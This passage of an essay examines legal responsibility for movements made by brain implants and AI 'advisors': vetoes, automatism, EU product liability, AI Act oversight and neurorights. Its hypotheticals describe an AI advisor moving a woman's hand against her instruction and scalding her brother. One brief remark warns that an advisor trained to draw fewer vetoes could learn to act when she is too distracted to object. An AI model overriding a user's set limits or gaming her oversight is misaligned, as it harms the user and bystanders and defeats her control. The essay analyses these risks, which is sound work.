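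Social pressure can also keep people from exercising their right to object. Mueller and colleagues describe a device that moves a person's hands off the keyboard to make her take a break. An employer facing a deadline could change the breaks, or employees could feel pressured to turn the device off. A switch would not protect them in either case, because the pressure determines whether they feel free to use it.

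A veto also has to change what the device does next. If the woman stops the advisor from lifting the glass and it keeps trying every ten minutes, she will eventually get tired of objecting. After two vetoes, the gate could require the advisor to ask before lifting the glass, until she restores its permission to lift it without asking. The maker should not simply train the advisor to receive fewer vetoes, because it could learn to lift the glass when she is too distracted to object.

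## Who answers for a movement the device made

A paralysed man in a clinical trial controls a robotic arm by mentally rehearsing movements, which a computer decodes using signals from a chip in his brain. One day, while he is frustrated with the research team, the robotic hand takes a cup from an assistant, crushes it and hurts the assistant. The man apologises for what he says must have been a malfunction, but he wonders whether his frustration played a part.

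Yuste and Goering (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, use this hypothetical case to illustrate what society may face, and leave it unresolved. Who answers for the injury depends on what happened between the man's brain and the robotic hand, and on which court hears the case. A criminal court would ask whether he deserves punishment, while a civil court can order a company to pay the assistant without blaming anyone.

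### Willing a movement and making one

A crime normally requires a guilty act as well as a guilty state of mind. The US Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a template, defines an act as a bodily movement. It treats a movement as involuntary if it doesn't come from the person's effort or determination, as with reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. English lawyers call the matching defence automatism.

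Suppose the man meant to crush the cup and hurt the assistant. His body never moved, so on a literal reading of the legal definition of an act, he committed none. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, find that result absurd and want lawmakers to widen the definition. A court could also treat the robotic arm as part of his body, though this would be harder with a drone in another building. If lawmakers instead counted every mental act that has an effect in the world, they would forbid BCI users to think certain thoughts while connected, and criminal law has long avoided punishing thoughts.

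The woman with the phone and the glass has the opposite problem. When the advisor sends her hand to the glass, her body moves, but the movement doesn't come from her effort or determination. If such a movement injured someone, she should have a defence of automatism.

Now suppose the man only pictured his hand crushing the cup. He has to imagine movements vividly to use the arm at all, and *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* notes that imagining a movement and intending it may produce only subtly different brain activity. Rainey and colleagues describe Bob, whose brain-controlled arm punches Alex during an argument. Bob says he didn't mean it, and this may be true. Hardly anyone would believe the same excuse from someone with ordinary arms, because people control their arms so well.

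A man with a neural implant might crush a cup he meant to pick up because the AI chose how hard to grip. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* draws on a theory that an action is intentional only if the person's intention accurately represents the movement and the person guides its execution. By that theory, if the man intended only to take the cup and the AI set the force, he did not crush it intentionally.

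A user might see the device tighten his fingers and do nothing. Failing to act is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to act, but someone who creates a danger can acquire such a duty. In R v Miller (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. By the same reasoning, a user who can veto the device's movements may have a duty to do so. But if the hand closes in half a second and the veto takes 0.7 seconds, he could not have prevented the resulting injury.

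### When a brain stimulator misfires

A faulty stimulator in the brain could itself cause a violent movement. Ligthart and colleagues compare this to suddenly developing epilepsy and think it could reduce or remove the person's responsibility.

In England, the verdict on a movement caused by an implant could depend on whether the court compares it to an epileptic seizure or to the effects of injected insulin. Courts treat a seizure as an internal cause, which leads to a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. They treat the effects of injected insulin as an external cause, which can lead to a full acquittal. Insulin seems the better comparison because a stimulator, though inside the skull, is a manufactured object that surgeons put there.

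Responsibility is harder to judge when a device stops working. Ligthart and colleagues imagine an offender whose implant suppresses his sexual arousal. He goes four years without offending, then the implant fails while he is queuing for groceries, and he touches a child. The failure only returns him to the self-control he had before the implant, which may have been enough for full responsibility. But if he had good reason to rely on the device, he also loses the ability to predict how his own mind will behave, which is a new impairment.

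### Using a device known to misfire

Automatism is a weaker defence for someone who could have foreseen the loss of control. In People v. Decina (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a driver who killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and drove anyway.

Every BCI user knows that the decoder sometimes makes mistakes. Rainey and colleagues point out that limited control seems to reduce a user's responsibility, but using a device despite knowing its limits could be reckless. They resolve this conflict by asking whether the person needs the device. In their example, Nina depends on a brain-controlled wheelchair, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally hits a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk.

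Whether Nina is to blame also depends on what "accidentally" means. Rainey and colleagues don't blame her if the chair malfunctioned, or if she saw the bystander but could not correct the chair's course in time. She may be responsible if steering took so much of her attention that she didn't see the bystander, and she is responsible if she ignored the risk of a collision.

This is a fair way to assign blame, but Nina's victim is hurt just as badly as Rick's, so Nina's need for the chair shouldn't reduce the victim's compensation. Need also varies from task toask. The woman needs her device to drink, but not to lift hot tea beside a child. Knowing that decoders make mistakes doesn't by itself make her reckless, because then she would be reckless every time she used her arm. It would be different if the advisor had grabbed hot cups three times that week and she had ignored a warning to switch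 it off.

### Whether responsibility disappears

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because neither the user nor the maker can predict or control what the machines do. *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* describes how this argument extends to neural devices, whose users share control with a machine. Ligthart and colleagues find a similar difficulty in criminal law. A court can hold one party responsible for another's action only if it finds that the first party had the power to control such actions and accepted them. It is uncertain whether anyone meets that test for a device that teaches itself.

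One reply is that the user should answer for the device as a driver answers for a car or an owner for a dog. Burwell and colleagues cite a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible for actions carried out through a BCI. According to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, a German survey also found strong support for this view, although another study by the same team found that users tended to deny responsibility for harmful or unsuccessful actions. The comparison with a dog suits a user who can control the device, but this woman can't restrain her own arm.

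*Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* proposes judging actions performed through these devices like actions with any other complex tool, so moral blame doesn't depend on first finding out whether the device decoded the user correctly. This works reasonably well for a decoder, but an advisor that picks whether the user reaches for a glass or a phone is choosing the goal, which ordinary tools don't do.

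Others would treat an unintended movement as a flaw in the device. This is the most practical reply, because the maker can be liable without having foreseen the particular reach. A company that lets software choose objects based on a person's habits knows that the software will sometimes choose wrongly, and can be negligent if it does too little about that. Nobody will deserve punishment for some injuries, as when a well-maintained brake fails, but the victim can still receive compensation.

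### Makers, software suppliers and clinicians

In Europe, the main route to compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this date one day earlier from the original 9 December, which appears in several law firms' summaries.

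Each member state must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself in a claim against a company.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product however the company supplies it, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect arose after the sale, but it can't use that defence if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A hacker's attack doesn't reduce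 the manufacturer's liability if the attack exploited a flaw in the product.

An update can also change which law applies. Suppose the woman received her implant in 2025. The old 1985 directive covers it, and lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product under that directive. In 2027 the maker sends an update that lets the advisor start movements by itself. If this is a "substantial modification", the implant counts as a product placed on the market in 2027 and the new rules cover it, whereas a minor repair would leave it under the old rules. DataGuidance notes that the same principle applies when an AI system changes substantially through continuous learning.

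The time limits for claims suit implants poorly. Legal 500 reports that claimants have three years from when they learn of the damage, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Someone might live with an implant for much longer than ten years, although a substantial modification restarts that limit.

If one company makes the implant and another supplies the advisor, the injured person can claim full damages from either company if its product or component was defective, and the companies can then divide the cost. The supplier can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the implant's design or from the implant maker's instructions.

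The Directive doesn't cover services such as a clinician's, so a patient who sues a clinician usually has to prove negligence under national law. A clinician who raised the advisor's share of control without telling the woman would be an obvious defendant. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

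According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, Italy has acted on its own with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from high-risk AI if the omission endangers life or safety. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product, so the law there has not changed yet.

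An American patient may have a weaker claim. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that once a device has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval, federal law blocks most state-law claims about its safety. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the agency's requirements.

### Which rules reach the movement itself

Most of these claims require an injury. Other laws apply before anyone is hurt, but some of them protect only the data a device reads from the nervous system and don't protect a person from being moved by it.

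| Rule | Covers unsanctioned movement? | Protects neural data? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US medical-device rules | Yes, if it makes the device unsafe or unable to perform as intended | Mainly through security requirements | Binding |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Only if the AI distorts a decision and significant harm is likely | No | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Yes, by requiring a way to intervene and stop | No | From 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices |
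| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025) | In principle, through autonomy and bodily integrity | Yes | Not binding |
| Chile's constitution, Article 19 | Yes, through physical and mental integrity | Yes | Binding |
| Neural-data laws in US states such as Colorado and California | No | Yes | Binding in those states |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts active implants in its highest risk class, so an independent body must assess them before sale. In both the EU and the US, makers must also report serious incidents. These rules are the strongest protection against dangerous movements, but they measure a device's performance against the purpose its maker has stated. If that purpose includes letting the advisor choose objects based on a person's habits, reaching for the glass is normal performance, even if this woman had forbidden it.

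The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It could apply to a brain stimulator that created an urge, and the Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces. But software that simply moves a person's arm doesn't distort their decision.

The oversight rules fit her case better, because they require a high-risk system to have a stop button or a similar way to halt it safely. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even once the duties apply, the Act gives the means of oversight to people chosen by the "deployer", a term that excludes someone using a system for personal purposes, so a clinic might control the stop button while the woman has no clear right to one at home.

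Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment against Emotiv, a company that sells EEG headsets, and ordered it to delete a former senator's brain data. That case concerned data, so it gives little indication of how the court would treat a device that moved someone's arm. State laws in Colorado and California are narrower still. They classify neural data as sensitive personal information, which might limit what the advisor's maker does with the woman's recordings but not how the device moves her hand.

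### New rights or existing ones

Yuste and Goering want to add "neurorights" to international treaties to protect people's bodily and mental integrity and their ability to choose their actions. Because declarations may not be binding, they also propose an international convention that defines prohibited uses of neurotechnology, and a United Nations working group to review whether states comply.

Existing rights have gaps. The European Convention on Human Rights gives absolute protection to freedom of thought, but Ligthart and colleagues explain that the European Court of Human Rights applies this protection only to views with a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion, and importance". It therefore covers a political conviction but probably not a sudden craving for water. A new right could cover the craving, but if it were also absolute, it might forbid emergency treatment of a suicidal patient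 who refuses help.

The case against new rights is that the European Convention on Human Rights already protects private life, which includes bodily and psychological integrity and personal data. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that a closed-loop brain device used without consent would infringe this right even if it worked from outside the skull. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also expressly protects physical and mental integrity. These rights are not absolute. For example, a state can justify interfering with private life to prevent crime.

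Existing rights seem sufficient in principle to cover movement. Sending current through a woman's arm without her permission interferes with her bodily integrity, whether or not an AI chose the timing. A new right could add more where a device changes what she wants. But human-rights treaties bind states, and a company supplies her advisor. She would gain more from an ordinary law that gave her a stop command, required a record of each movement and let her bring a claim over an override even if it caused no injury.

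### Hot tea and the evidence

Suppose the glass holds hot tea and her brother is sitting beside her. She has told the advisor to ask before it handles anything hot. She tries to reach for her phone, but the advisor lifts the glass without asking, and the tea scalds her brother's hand.

| Who | What they would need to prove |
|---|---|
| Her brother, against the maker | A defect, the scald and the link between them; the record should show that the device lifted a hot glass without asking |
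| The maker, in its defence | For example, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, where national law allows this defence |
| The software supplier, in its defence | That its advisor sent a correct request and the implant maker's controls failed |
| Her brother, against the clinician | That the clinician set up the device carelessly and this caused the scald |
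| Her brother, against the woman | That she knew of a specific danger and took no reasonable precaution |
| A prosecutor, against the woman | That she willed the movement, or was at fault beforehand, and had the state of mind the crime requires |

The maker probably holds most of the evidence, and the most useful item would probably be the device's record. Under the Directive, her brother can ask the court to order disclosure once he has made a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

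The woman's own account would carry less weight. Christensen, Rödiger and colleagues (2024), in *Volition and control in law and in brain science*, note that "I did not do it" can be true, a lie, or an honest report from someone who acted without feeling in control. Courts are rightly sceptical of the last claim because liars have a strong reason to make it. She could also be mistaken, since people sometimes misjudge whether a stimulator moved them. In England she would have to produce some evidence of automatism, usually from an expert, before the prosecution had to disprove it.

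If the tea had stayed in the glass, her brother would have no claim, and hers would be weak. The Directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a few seconds without control of an arm. She could sue a hacker or an employer who deliberately moved her hand, because touching someone without consent is a civil wrong even if it does no damage. But that claim generally requires that someone intended the contact, and nobody did here. She might have a claim for breach of contract if the maker had promised that the device would ask first.
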